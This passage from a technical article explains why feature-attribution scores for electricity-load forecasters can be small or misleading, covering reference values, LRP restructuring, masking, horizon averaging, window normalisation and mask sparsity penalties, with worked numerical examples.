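To avoid this compression, researchers usually explain a classifier's logits, the scores it computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use logits as the output to explain for multi-class problems. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also attributes logits, partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when a language model is very confident about the next token. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) had already cited the same recommendation from the developers of DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

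Logits can mislead in the opposite direction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an input that raises every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes a case where an input has no effect on a class's probability, but the gradient of that class's logit can be any size.

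A logit is an unbounded real number, so analysts who explain logits are already explaining a real-valued output. The main difference is that a forecast has no decision boundary. Log-odds of 0 mean that the classifier is undecided, which makes 0 a useful reference point for explaining its output. A forecast of 0 megawatts means a blackout, and few people want an explanation relative to that.

### Units and reference values

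Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that when a model predicts a quantity, the attribution scores can have the same unit as the prediction. An operator can compare a score of 150 megawatts with the output of a power station, whereas a score in log-odds has no such practical meaning. The unit only has this meaning if the scores are additive, so Letzgus and colleagues prefer methods such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to plain gradients. They warn that an analyst can rescale any set of scores to give the right total, but that this is unlikely to make the individual scores correct.

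Their advice on units also helps with interpreting small scores. A developer can train a network on standardised data but should convert its outputs back to the original unit. If the standard deviation of the load is 200 megawatts, a score of 0.05 on standardised data corresponds to 10 megawatts. Whether that is a weak effect depends on how much 10 megawatts matters to the utility.

The other consequence is that the user has to choose a reference value. Asking why the forecast is 1,200 megawatts and not 1,000 is different from asking why it is 1,200 and not 1,150. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, even if the analyst never states it. A software default such as all-zero inputs can therefore determine which question about the forecast is answered, without the user noticing.

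Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction. Two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the selling price is the higher bid:

y = max(P₁, P₂)

With a reference value of 0, the explanation has to account for the whole price of 1,100. The first bidder adds 1,100 if the other bid is absent and 200 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 650. The second bidder adds 900 or nothing in the same two cases, so its Shapley value is 450.

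Now suppose the seller considers the item worth 1,000 and won't sell it for less. The seller wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100. The second bidder would not have paid even the base price, so the first bidder gets all the credit.

| | Bid | Score with reference 0 | Score with reference 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder | 1,100 | 650 | 100 |
| Second bidder | 900 | 450 | 0 |

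The second bidder's scores of 0 and 450 are both correct because they are answers to different questions. The seller could instead train a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 and explain its output. Letzgus and colleagues advise against this because many functions cross 1,000 at the same place, and most of them give the wrong price elsewhere. Explaining one of them could assign the wrong amounts to the bidders.

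A closer reference value usually makes the scores smaller. With 1,000 megawatts as the replacement value for each reading, the small forecaster's scores for 6 p.m. tomorrow were 150, 60 and −30. Suppose that a day earlier, it had forecast 1,150 megawatts for 6 p.m. today, from readings of 1,200, 1,130 and 710. An operator may want to know why the new forecast is 50 megawatts higher. Using the earlier readings as replacement values gives:

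- latest 6 p.m. reading: 0.6 × (1,250 − 1,200) = 30
- 6 p.m. reading from the day before: 0.3 × (1,200 − 1,130) = 21
- 11 p.m. reading: 0.1 × (700 − 710) = −1

All three scores are smaller because there is less to explain. They are also more useful to this operator, because the 11 p.m. reading was low on both days and explains almost none of the change.

Economists use the same kind of comparison. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) lists how each new data release changed the estimate of current economic growth. The impact of a release is its weight times the difference between the actual figure and the model's forecast. In one entry, real disposable personal income grew 0.041% in a month instead of the forecast 0.234%. With a weight of 0.007, this lowered the growth estimate by about 0.001 percentage points, from 2.08%. The effect is tiny, and nothing suggests that the calculation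 missed a larger one. The New York Fed (2023) has since relaunched the estimate with a new model, and its weekly updates still show the impact of new releases.

Small scores can also be informative. Letzgus and colleagues explained a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face contributed when the reference value was 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes when it was 80. For a 50-year-old compared with a reference value of 40, no facial feature had a strongly positive or negative score. They conclude that the network detected nothing unusual for that age group. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the scores divide roughly ten years among the image's 40,000 pixels.

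### How to move the reference value

Subtracting 1,000 from the auction model's output isn't enough to change what the Shapley values explain, because they depend on differences between outputs, and those stay the same. With zeros as replacement bids, the scores would still be 650 and 450, although only 100 remains to be explained.

An analyst can instead choose replacement bids that give a price of 1,000, but there are many such pairs. Two bids of 1,000 give the expected scores of 100 and 0. Bids of 0 and 1,000 also give a price of 1,000, but the scores are then 150 and −50. The second bidder's score is negative because changing the replacement bid of 1,000 to the real bid of 900 can lower the price. Averaging over many pairs makes the scores depend less on one arbitrary choice but takes more computation.

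Another option is to keep the zero bids and explain max(0, y − 1,000), which removes everything below the base price. This gives 100 and 0. It works only if the reference value lies between the output with everything masked and the actual output, and the clipping can introduce its own bias.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a different remedy. LRP passes the network's output back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. It needs no replacement values. Subtracting a reference value from the output changes only the constant in the last layer, which LRP treats as unexplained, so the input scores stay essentially the same.

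Letzgus and colleagues propose two solutions. One is retraining, in which a developer trains a second network to predict the original network's output minus the reference value, using examples whose outputs fall within a chosen range around that value. The developer freezes the constant in the last layer, because the new network could otherwise learn the shift there and change nothing else. But the new network may reach similar predictions in a different way, and then its explanation would not describe the original network.

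Restructuring avoids this problem by rewriting the last layers without changing what the network computes. If aⱼ are the activations of the last hidden layer and wⱼ their weights, the shifted output is

y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ + b, with ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t)

where ỹ is the reference value and b is the layer's constant. The analyst chooses t so that the activations ãⱼ account for exactly ỹ. Large activations, which tend to represent broad effects, lose most of their value, while small ones keep more of theirs. A further step rewrites each shifted neuron as three ordinary ones so that LRP can handle it.

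In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half the difference between them, or 1,000 + 100. With a reference value of 1,000, t is 100. The sum keeps 100 of its 2,000 and the difference keeps 100 of its 200. After halving, each contributes 50 of the 100 left above the reference value. The sum's share of the explanation falls from 91% to 50%, which makes the difference between the bids much more visible.

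Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, few enough to compute Shapley values for comparison. As a simple alternative, they multiplied the original LRP scores by the fraction of the output above the reference value. Compared with this scaling, restructuring reduced the squared error against the Shapley values by more than 22%, and retraining reduced it by 17%. On a scale where random scores with the correct total have an error of 1, the errors for restructuring ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, so some explanations were still far from the Shapley values. The Shapley values also depended on clipping, so the test measures agreement with one reasonable answer when others are possible.

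Restructuring depends on the weights of a particular output, and Letzgus and colleagues note that a network with several outputs needs a separate restructuring for each. A 24-hour forecast with one output per hour would therefore need 24 restructurings.

An example from chemistry suggests that a distant reference value can hide a change in the input. Letzgus and colleagues explained a network that predicts the energy of molecules, then stretched one bond in a molecule. With a reference value of zero, the attribution scores before and after the change looked almost the same. After they retrained the network with a reference value based on the average energy per atom, the scores dropped around the stretched bond. But the retrained network also predicted a larger energy change (2.46 electronvolts, compared with 1.45 for the original), so some of the contrast may come from differences between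 the networks rather than from the reference value.

In later work, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, divide the output into ranges and explain each range separately. For ranges of width τ, the part of the output in range m is

zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ)

and the parts add up to y. With ranges of 400 megawatts, a forecast of 1,200 has three parts of 400 each, and explaining only the highest one answers why the forecast is above 800.

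Letzgus, Müller and Montavon applied this method to a model that predicts the ratings of Spanish red wines. Price was by far the most important input in the ordinary explanation of excellent wines. When the explanation instead compared excellent wines with good ones, price's contribution almost vanished, and the other quality-related inputs together mattered much more. On five datasets, the method improved a masking-based measure of faithfulness by 1.9–10.6% with Integrated Gradients and by 2.5–50.7% with LRP. They leave time-series forecasting to future work.

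### Positive and negative effects

Masking an important input usually lowers a classifier's probability for the class it predicted, but it can raise or lower a forecast. In *BEExAI*, a software library for testing explanations, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) therefore treat regression separately, ranking inputs by the absolute values of their scores and measuring the absolute change in the prediction.

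The small forecaster's midnight forecast shows why this is necessary. With 1,000 megawatts as the replacement value, today's 6 p.m. reading scores 50, yesterday's scores −20, and the 11 p.m. reading scores −240. Ranking the scores from highest to lowest puts the 11 p.m. reading last, even though it has by far the strongest effect. A test that masks the top-ranked inputs first would start with today's 6 p.m. reading, and masking it moves the forecast by only 50 megawatts.

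Sithakoul and colleagues found this problem in a model of diamond prices. When they removed features in order of signed score, their measure of sufficiency fell noticeably for features with large positive scores, changed little in the middle, and fell again for those with large negative scores. When they ranked features by absolute score instead, the largest changes came first, as expected.

Absolute values solve the ranking problem but drop the signs, which the operator still needs. They also don't stop opposite effects from cancelling when an analyst masks several inputs. As the analyst masks the midnight forecast's inputs from strongest to weakest, the forecast moves from 660 megawatts to 900, then to 850 and finally to 870. The total change is 240 megawatts with one reading masked, 190 with two and 210 with all three.

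Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, expect such paths in regression. They note that predictions change less steadily than in image classification as inputs switch to their replacement values, and that neither end of the path has to be near zero. They keep the signs by switching the inputs in two orders, one starting with the inputs expected to raise the prediction most and the other with those expected to lower it most. They then measure how far each path departs from a straight line between its two ends.

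For the midnight forecast, both paths have endpoints of 660 and 870 megawatts. One order gives 900 and 920 at the two intermediate points and the other gives 610 and 630, a difference of 290 megawatts at each point. Random orders would average to the straight line between the endpoints, because this forecaster is additive.

Hama and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be interesting when the input and the baseline give the same forecast. Suppose today's 6 p.m. reading had been 1,050, yesterday's 1,000 and the 11 p.m. reading 700. The small forecaster would predict 1,020 megawatts for 6 p.m. tomorrow, the same value it gives when every reading is 1,000. The total difference is zero because today's 6 p.m. reading raises the forecast by 30 megawatts and the 11 p.m. reading lowers it by 30.

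### When influence is spread over the window

Some forecasters really do depend only slightly on each input. The simplest example predicts the average of the last 96 readings:

ŷ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉₆) / 96

Each reading has a weight of 1/96, or about 0.010. Replacing today's 6 p.m. reading of 1,250 megawatts with 1,000 lowers the forecast by 2.6 megawatts. That is the reading's whole effect, so an explanation that reported a larger one would be wrong.

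Choosing another attribution method wouldn't change this result. Masking, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the score wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) on a linear forecaster. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that the same is true of any method with three properties:

- Completeness: the scores are additive.
- Sensitivity: an input that never affects the output has a score of zero.
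- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

A linear forecaster is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. For each term, sensitivity gives every other input a score of zero, and completeness gives the term's own input the full change. Linearity then adds the scores across terms. An input with a small weight therefore gets a small score unless its reading is very far from its replacement value.

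For smooth nonlinear models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the score is a gradient times the change in the input, plus a remainder. Their upper bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and with how sharply the model curves. With 96 inputs, the bound may be too loose to rule out large scores.

Averages are an extreme case, but it is possible to estimate how large a typical effect should be in a good forecaster. Suppose the 96 readings are uncorrelated with each other and equally useful, and measure each one in its own standard deviations. Let R² be the share of the target's variance that the best linear predictor explains. The variance of that predictor, with the target's variance set to 1, is

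w₁² + w₂² + … + w_L² = R²

where L is the number of inputs. If all the weights have the same size, each is

w = √(R²/L)

The typical effect is how many standard deviations the forecast moves when one reading changes by one standard deviation. With R² = 0.5 and L = 96, it is 0.072. If the target has a standard deviation of 200 megawatts, that is about 14 megawatts, even though the readings together explain half of the variance.

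Load readings are correlated, which usually makes the individual effects smaller still. At the other extreme, all 96 inputs are identical copies that share the weight equally. Together they must have a weight of √0.5, or 0.707, so each has 0.707/96 = 0.0074. For correlations in between, if every pair of readings has the same correlation c and all have the same weight,

w = √( R² / [L(1 + (L − 1)c)] )

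which gives the following effects for R² = 0.5 and L = 96:

| Correlation between readings | Effect in standard deviations | Effect in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effect by more than two thirds. The forecast has the same accuracy and the same standard deviation, 141 megawatts, in every row, and only the effect of each individual reading differs.

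The assumption of equal weights matters a great deal, however, because a forecaster that put the full weight of 0.707 on one of the identical copies would make the same forecasts. Training that penalises the sum of squared weights favours spreading the weight across the copies, because that sum is 0.5 when one copy has all the weight and about 0.005 when 96 copies share it equally. Other forms of training may concentrate it on one or a few copies.

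Correlated readings can also have large weights of opposite signs. A forecaster that continues the latest change predicts 2x₉₆ − x₉₅, which is the last reading plus its increase over the one before. Masking either reading alone can change this forecast a lot, even if the two readings are almost equal. High correlation therefore makes small effects plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

If only three of the 96 readings are useful, and those three are equally useful and uncorrelated, the formula with R² = 0.5 gives each of them an effect of √(0.5/3) = 0.41 standard deviations, or 82 megawatts. The size of each effect depends less on the length of the look-back window than on the number of readings the forecaster uses.

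The size of each effect also depends on how predictable the target is. If 96 uncorrelated readings explain 90% of the variance, each has an effect of 0.097 standard deviations. If they explain 10%, the effect is 0.032. For a forecaster with a calendar covariate, the relevant share is the variance that the readings explain beyond what the calendar explains. Such a forecaster might get most of the daily cycle from the hour of the day, leaving little for past load to explain even when the forecast is very accurate.

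Classifiers also show weak effects when influence is spread across many inputs. Suppose 96 inputs contribute equally to log-odds of 7. Each contributes 0.073, and masking one lowers the probability by about 0.00007. The same change in log-odds would be easier to notice near the decision boundary, where it changes the probability by almost 0.02.

### Real-valued forecasts with one strong input

The simplest forecasters also provide counterexamples. A last-value forecaster predicts that the load will stay at its latest reading, so that reading has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. If the 11 p.m. reading is 700 megawatts, the forecast is 700 for every hour of the next day. Replacing the reading with 1,000 raises every forecast by 300 megawatts.

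A seasonal version repeats the load from the same hour one day earlier. Its forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is today's 6 p.m. reading of 1,250 megawatts, and replacing that reading with 1,000 lowers the forecast by 250 megawatts. Each hour of the horizon again depends on a single reading, but a different one. Averaging the scores over all 24 hours would make each reading's effect look 24 times smaller than it is for its own hour.

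These forecasters are linear and real-valued, like the 96-reading average, and an analyst can explain all of them with the same method and replacement values. The large difference in their scores comes entirely from the weights.

### How effects fade over the horizon

A reading can have a strong effect on the next hour and almost none on the same hour tomorrow. In a first-order autoregression, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise, with all values measured from the mean. If that fraction is 0.9, the best forecast h steps ahead is

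ŷₕ = 0.9ʰ × x_L

where x_L is the latest reading. The earlier readings have no weight at any step, because the latest one already contains all the useful information. If the mean is 1,000 megawatts and the latest reading is 700, its effect on the forecast changes as follows:

| Step | Weight of the latest reading | Effect in megawatts | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −270 | 0.81 |
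| 6 | 0.53 | −159 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.28 | −85 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.08 | −24 | 0.006 |

At step 24, all 96 scores are small, even though the influence is still entirely in one reading. The effect is weak because the past contains very little information about a value 24 steps away, so the best forecast is close to the mean.

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, give a more general version of this result. For a forecast that minimises squared error,

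variance of the target = variance of the forecast + mean squared error

If a series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations stay constant over time, the error of the best forecast can't fall as the horizon gets longer, because a forecast made earlier has less information. The variance of the forecast therefore can't rise. When the forecast varies less from one window to the next, the inputs have a smaller combined effect on it.

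The variance doesn't have to fall at every step, though. Suppose each hour's load, measured from the mean, is 0.9 times the load at the same hour the day before, plus noise. The best forecast for each of the next 24 hours then puts a weight of 0.9 on one reading, and on the second day the weight is 0.81, so effects would hardly fade over two days. For a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the best forecast is the last value, and its weight stays at 1 for any horizon. A random walk isn't stationary, so the result doesn't apply to it in this form.

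Trained forecasters don't always follow the rule either, because it describes the best possible forecast. Patton and Timmermann developed it as a test and found that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and inflation departed from optimality. The same test could be useful for explanations. If a forecaster's predictions for a stationary series vary more at step 24 than at step 1, some of the strong effects at step 24 may be overreactions to the inputs. They are still real effects on the forecast, and a faithful explanation should report them.

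Comparing the effect of one reading with that of the whole window helps to separate spread influence from low predictability. The table shows how far each forecast moves when the most influential reading rises by 200 megawatts, and when every reading does:

| Forecaster | One reading | Every reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 96 readings | 2 | 200 |
| Last value | 200 | 200 |
| First-order autoregression, step 1 | 180 | 180 |
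| First-order autoregression, step 24 | 16 | 16 |

All four outputs are real numbers, so a real-valued output alone can't explain the weak effects. Each reading has a small effect on the average because 96 readings share the influence, while readings have a small effect on the autoregression's forecast at step 24 because the future is hard to predict from the window. The comparison is harder to interpret for a nonlinear forecaster, where masking one reading can also have little effect because the forecaster can use another reading instead.

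## How the method itself can shrink an effect

An attribution method can give a small score to a reading, or a group of readings, that the forecaster relies on heavily. The cause may be duplicate inputs, averaging over the horizon, the replacement value, window normalisation, or the way the method penalises or adds up its scores. The arithmetic is usually correct in these cases, but the score measures something narrower than what the user wanted to know.

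### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose two inputs always have the same value s, the forecast is 0.5s + 0.5s, and the true outcome is s, so the error is zero. If masking replaces an input with 0, masking one input gives a forecast of 0.5s and a squared error of 0.25s². Masking both gives a forecast of 0 and a squared error of s².

Masking one input at a time assigns 0.25s² to each, for a total of 0.5s², which is half of their joint contribution. Shapley values add up to the full s². Restoring an input reduces the error by 0.75s² if it is restored first and by 0.25s² if it is restored second, so each input gets the average, 0.5s².

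The shortfall grows with the number of copies. If n identical inputs share the weight equally, masking one gives a score of s²/n², and the n separate scores add up to s²/n. With 96 copies, that sum is about 1% of the score from masking them all together.

This shrinkage comes from squaring the error. Masking either input moves the forecast by 0.5s and masking both moves it by s, so the effects on the forecast add up. Zhao and colleagues show that effects add up this way in any linear forecaster, and that squared error adds a term for each pair of inputs. Masking one input at a time misses those terms. For a linear model, an analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the forecast instead of its error.

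Masking one input at a time can miss the effect of duplicated inputs in a nonlinear forecaster. Suppose the forecast is the larger of two readings, max(x₀, x₁), both readings are 1,250 megawatts, and masking replaces a reading with 1,000. Masking either reading alone leaves the forecast at 1,250, so both single effects are zero. Masking both lowers the forecast by 250, and each reading's Shapley value is half of that, 125.

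Zhao and colleagues tested the squared-error case on synthetic data with eight variables. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the outcome, and the other six were noise. The table shows how much of the pair's joint value each method credited to it, averaged over ten runs:

| Correlation between the copies | One-at-a-time masking | TempShap's Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
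| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

In the last row, the results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 32 and 47 percentage points) that the methods can't be told apart. The gap in the other rows therefore seems to come from the redundancy.

The 50% fits a model that simply adds two half-weighted copies better than it fits the explanation from Zhao and colleagues, which is that the remaining copy compensates for the missing one. Adding the copies would give 50%, while a model that could rely fully on one copy would give a figure near zero.

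Shapley values don't always give a pair of inputs exactly its joint value, because additivity fixes only the total for all inputs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with each variable's whole history as a single player, the pair received 347% of its joint value, split unevenly between the two copies. One possible reason they give is that masking one copy's whole history but not the other's creates inputs unlike any real data. They acknowledge that they showed the redundancy mechanism only on synthetic data.

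Masking inputs in groups also works, as *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) notes for several masking methods, but the groups are hard to choose. Masking every pair of 96 readings takes 4,560 runs, and if the model takes the maximum of three duplicate readings, masking any two of them still has no effect. It helps to know where duplicates are likely, such as in neighbouring hours or at the same hour on different days.

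### Averaging over the horizon

In a 24-hour forecast, each reading has 24 effects, one for each hour, and a single summary can hide most of them. Suppose reading A raises the forecast for one hour by 240 megawatts and doesn't change the others. Reading B raises the forecast by 20 megawatts for twelve hours and lowers it by 20 for the other twelve. Reading C raises the forecast by 10 megawatts for every hour.

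| Summary over 24 hours, in megawatts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of absolute values | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Root mean square | 49 | 20 | 10 |
| Largest absolute value | 240 | 20 | 10 |

In the plain average, B's effects cancel out, although B might control the difference between day and night. The average also makes A look the same as C. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, but A's effect still shrinks to 1/24 of its size.

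Gradient methods can average in a less obvious way, because a backward pass starts from a single number. When Zheng and colleagues computed gradient-based scores for comparison with IB-Forecast, they used half the sum of the squared forecasts, ½Σₕŷₕ². Its gradient with respect to reading i is

Σₕ ŷₕ × ∂ŷₕ/∂xᵢ

so each step's gradient counts in proportion to the forecast for that step. On standardised data, the evening forecasts may be positive and the night forecasts negative. If a reading raises all 24 forecasts equally and those forecasts average zero, its score is exactly zero. The reading moves the whole forecast up, and the summary misses it.

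The remedy is to keep a separate score for each horizon step, as Nixtla's library and TempShap do. If a report has room for only one effect per reading, the largest effect and the hour when it occurs are often more useful than the average.

### The replacement value

Today's 6 p.m. reading, 1,250 megawatts, has a weight of 0.6 in the 6 p.m. formula, so masking it changes the forecast by 0.6 times the difference between that reading and its replacement. Suppose the load was 1,230 megawatts at 5 p.m. and 1,240 at 7 p.m.

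| Replacement for the 6 p.m. reading | Value | Effect in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reading and its two neighbours | 1,240 | 6 |
| Straight line between the neighbours | 1,235 | 9 |
| Usual load at 6 p.m. for this window | 1,180 | 42 |
| Window mean | 1,000 | 150 |
| Zero | 0 | 750 |

Load changes slowly, so interpolating between the neighbouring readings almost restores the masked one, and the measured effect is tiny. The 9 megawatts reflect only the information that the reading adds beyond its neighbours, so the forecaster may still rely on the evening peak.

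The moving average that Crabbé and van der Schaar offer for Dynamask shrinks the effect further because it includes the masked reading itself. With W neighbours on each side, the reading has a weight of 1/(2W + 1) in its own replacement, which is a third in the table. A wider average is closer to the daily mean and usually gives a larger effect for a peak reading.

Inserting the mean can exaggerate an effect instead. Suppose a forecaster continues the latest change, and the last three loads are 800, 740 and 700 megawatts. Its midnight forecast is 700 − 40 = 660. Replacing the middle reading with the mean, 1,000, makes the load appear to jump by 200 megawatts and then fall by 300 within two hours. The forecast drops to 400, an effect of 260 megawatts. With the interpolated value, 750, the forecast is 650 and the effect is only 10. The larger figure is the forecaster's true response to that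 input, but it is of little use for understanding ordinary evenings, when the load never changes this way.

A reading can also get a score near zero because it is close to the replacement value. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this problem for images, where dark pixels get almost no score if the path starts from zeros. In standardised load data, the same happens to average readings. If today's 6 p.m. load had been 1,002 megawatts, its score would be 1.2 megawatts with the mean as the replacement value, but −107 megawatts with the usual 6 p.m. load of 1,180 megawatts. From the second score, the operator can see that the normal evening peak was missing.

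*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a starting input for which the model's output is near zero. That advice is less useful for forecasts, because a standardised output of zero is an average load. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) warns against replacing inputs with zeros in regression, and instead tests the mean of the window and the mean of the whole series.

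Trying several replacement values shows how much the choice affects the result. According to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), earlier studies mostly used the mean or zero. Its experiments, on classifiers, use constants from −2 to 2 on standardised series. For a series with a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 200, that range is 600 to 1,400 megawatts. As the replacement for today's 6 p.m. reading increases across that range, the reading's measured effect falls from 390 megawatts to −90, reaching zero at a replacement value of 1,250. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023), which also studies classifiers, suggests that a single replacement strategy isn't enough to choose a suitable attribution technique.

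The best baseline depends on the question. If an operator wants to know what was unusual about today, the usual load for that hour is a good choice, and if they want to know why the forecast is above average, the window mean is better. The explanation should include the baseline value.

How masked values are replaced may change the size of an effect more than its location. Zhao and colleagues compared training means with averages over real values on nine forecasters with 24-step windows, and the average position of the scores moved by at most 1.4 steps. When they estimated the masked values from the remaining inputs, the average position moved by about one step or less for eight forecasters and by three steps for the ninth.

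### Window normalisation

Like IB-Forecast, many recent forecasters normalise each window with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, run a network g on the result, and then undo the normalisation:

F(x) = μ + σ g((x − μ)/σ)

*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with PatchTST, a Transformer forecaster, on customers and dates that were not in the training data. On Electricity, with 168 hours of input and 24 of output, normalising each window gave a squared error of 0.93, compared with 23.55 when using one mean and standard deviation for all the data. On Traffic, normalising each window raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. The standard version also rescales the normalised window with two learned numbers. Removing these numbers hardly changed the error, and they don't affect the derivations below because g can absorb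 them.

Take a forecaster with one variable and add c megawatts to every reading in the window. The mean rises by c, while the standard deviation and the normalised window stay the same. Every forecast therefore rises by exactly c:

F(x + c) = F(x) + c

Differentiating with respect to c gives, for each horizon step h,

Σᵢ ∂Fₕ/∂xᵢ = 1

The gradients of each output step add up to 1 regardless of training, so their average over a window of L readings is always 1/L. That is 0.0104 for a window of 96 readings and 0.0020 for one of 512.

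*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* proves the corresponding result for linear networks. If Aₕⱼ is the weight that the linear layer gives to reading j for step h, the weight in the complete forecaster is

1/L + Aₕⱼ − (1/L) Σₖ Aₕₖ

The first term comes from the window mean, so each reading still has a weight of 1/L even if every weight in the linear layer is zero.

But an average of 1/L doesn't limit the size of any single gradient. The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the 6 p.m. formula add up to 1, and so do the weights of 2 and −1 in a forecaster that continues the latest change. If all 96 gradients are close to 0.01, the forecaster really is responding mainly to the overall level.

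Covariates face a stricter constraint when the forecaster normalises each variable separately. Suppose the window also contains past temperatures. Lowering them all by 5 degrees doesn't change the load forecast, because normalisation removes the shift and no later step adds it back. The temperature gradients for each output step therefore add up to 0. Multiplying all the temperatures by the same positive number doesn't change the forecast either, so their gradient-times-input scores also add up to 0.

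A chart that adds up the temperature scores over time would then show no effect, however strongly the forecast depends on when it was warm or cold. Adding up absolute values instead avoids this cancellation. It still can't reveal an effect of a uniform cold spell through the temperature readings, because the forecast doesn't change when all the readings shift by the same amount. Berthelier and colleagues make the general point that removing the level and scale of the input can discard useful information.

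Normalisation also affects Integrated Gradients. Multiplying every value in the window by a positive number a multiplies the means and standard deviations by a and leaves the normalised window unchanged, so

F(ax) = aF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by a shows that the gradient at ax is the same as the gradient at x. On the path from zero to the real window, every point has the form αx, so the gradient is constant and

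xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is gradient times input. The equality ignores the small constant that software adds to σ to prevent division by zero, which matters only very close to the start of the path. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves the same equality for any network whose output scales with its input in this way, and builds such networks by removing the bias term from every layer. Window normalisation gives a forecaster the same property without removing the bias terms.

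The gradient is therefore the same number at all fifty points along this path. The path is meant to pick up effects that the gradient at the real input misses, but here it can't. If the forecast is the higher of two peaks, the lower peak scores zero with both methods.

Starting the path at the window mean doesn't help, because every point on it has the same normalised window. Zheng and colleagues start there and take 32 steps, but if the forecaster normalises each window, all 32 gradients are equal for any single horizon step. The starting window needs a different shape, such as a typical daily profile or a real window from another week.

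Masking has a different problem, because changing one reading also changes the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and through them the normalised value of every other reading. Suppose the load window has a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 200 megawatts. Suppose also that the network's output doesn't depend on its input, and it always places the 6 p.m. forecast one standard deviation above the mean.

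| Today's 6 p.m. reading | Window mean | Standard deviation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (real value) | 1,000.0 | 200.0 | 1,200.0 |
| 1,000 | 997.4 | 198.3 | 1,195.7 |
| 0 | 987.0 | 222.7 | 1,209.7 |

Replacing the evening peak with zero raises the forecast by almost 10 megawatts, because the zero is an outlier that increases the standard deviation by more than it lowers the mean. An analyst could easily conclude that today's high peak lowered tomorrow's forecast.

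The distortion is larger when most of the window is masked, as in the early steps of a Shapley calculation. If 95 readings are at 1,000 megawatts and one keeps a higher real value, that reading's normalised value is √95, or about 9.7, whether the real value is 1,250 or 1,001. The network's training data probably included few normalised values that large.

Zheng and colleagues avoid these side effects by keeping μ and σ at their original values while masking inputs. In the example above, every reading then has an effect of zero, which is correct for a network that ignores its input. But the explanation must list the level and scale separately, or it will omit the source of the whole forecast.

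Another option is to calculate the mean and standard deviation from the unmasked readings alone. *CoIFNet* (2025) does this to forecast from windows with missing values, and *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) does it to keep hidden target values from leaking into the statistics. Neither paper developed the technique for explanations. The technique treats a masked reading as truly absent, but the statistics become unreliable when few readings remain, and the standard deviation is zero when only one remains.

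### Penalties that set the number of important inputs

*FLEXtime* (2024) points out that a mask keeping every input reproduces the prediction perfectly, so methods that learn a mask need an objective that also favours sparse masks. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (2020), for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the mask values.

When influence is spread over the window, this penalty largely determines the result. Consider a forecaster that averages 96 standardised readings, each one standard deviation above a replacement value of 0. Closing one gate changes the forecast by 1/96, which costs (1/96)², or about 0.0001, in squared error. If the penalty for each open gate is λ, closing k gates gives a total of

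(k/96)² + λ(96 − k)

which is lowest when k is about 4,608λ:

| Penalty λ | Gates closed | Gates open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 92 | 4 |

The forecaster is the same in every row, and all 96 readings matter equally. The objective doesn't favour any four hours over any others, so a mask with four open gates doesn't show that the forecast depends on those four in particular. Closing gates changes the forecast even less when some readings are above the replacement value and others are below it, because closing one of each can leave the forecast unchanged.

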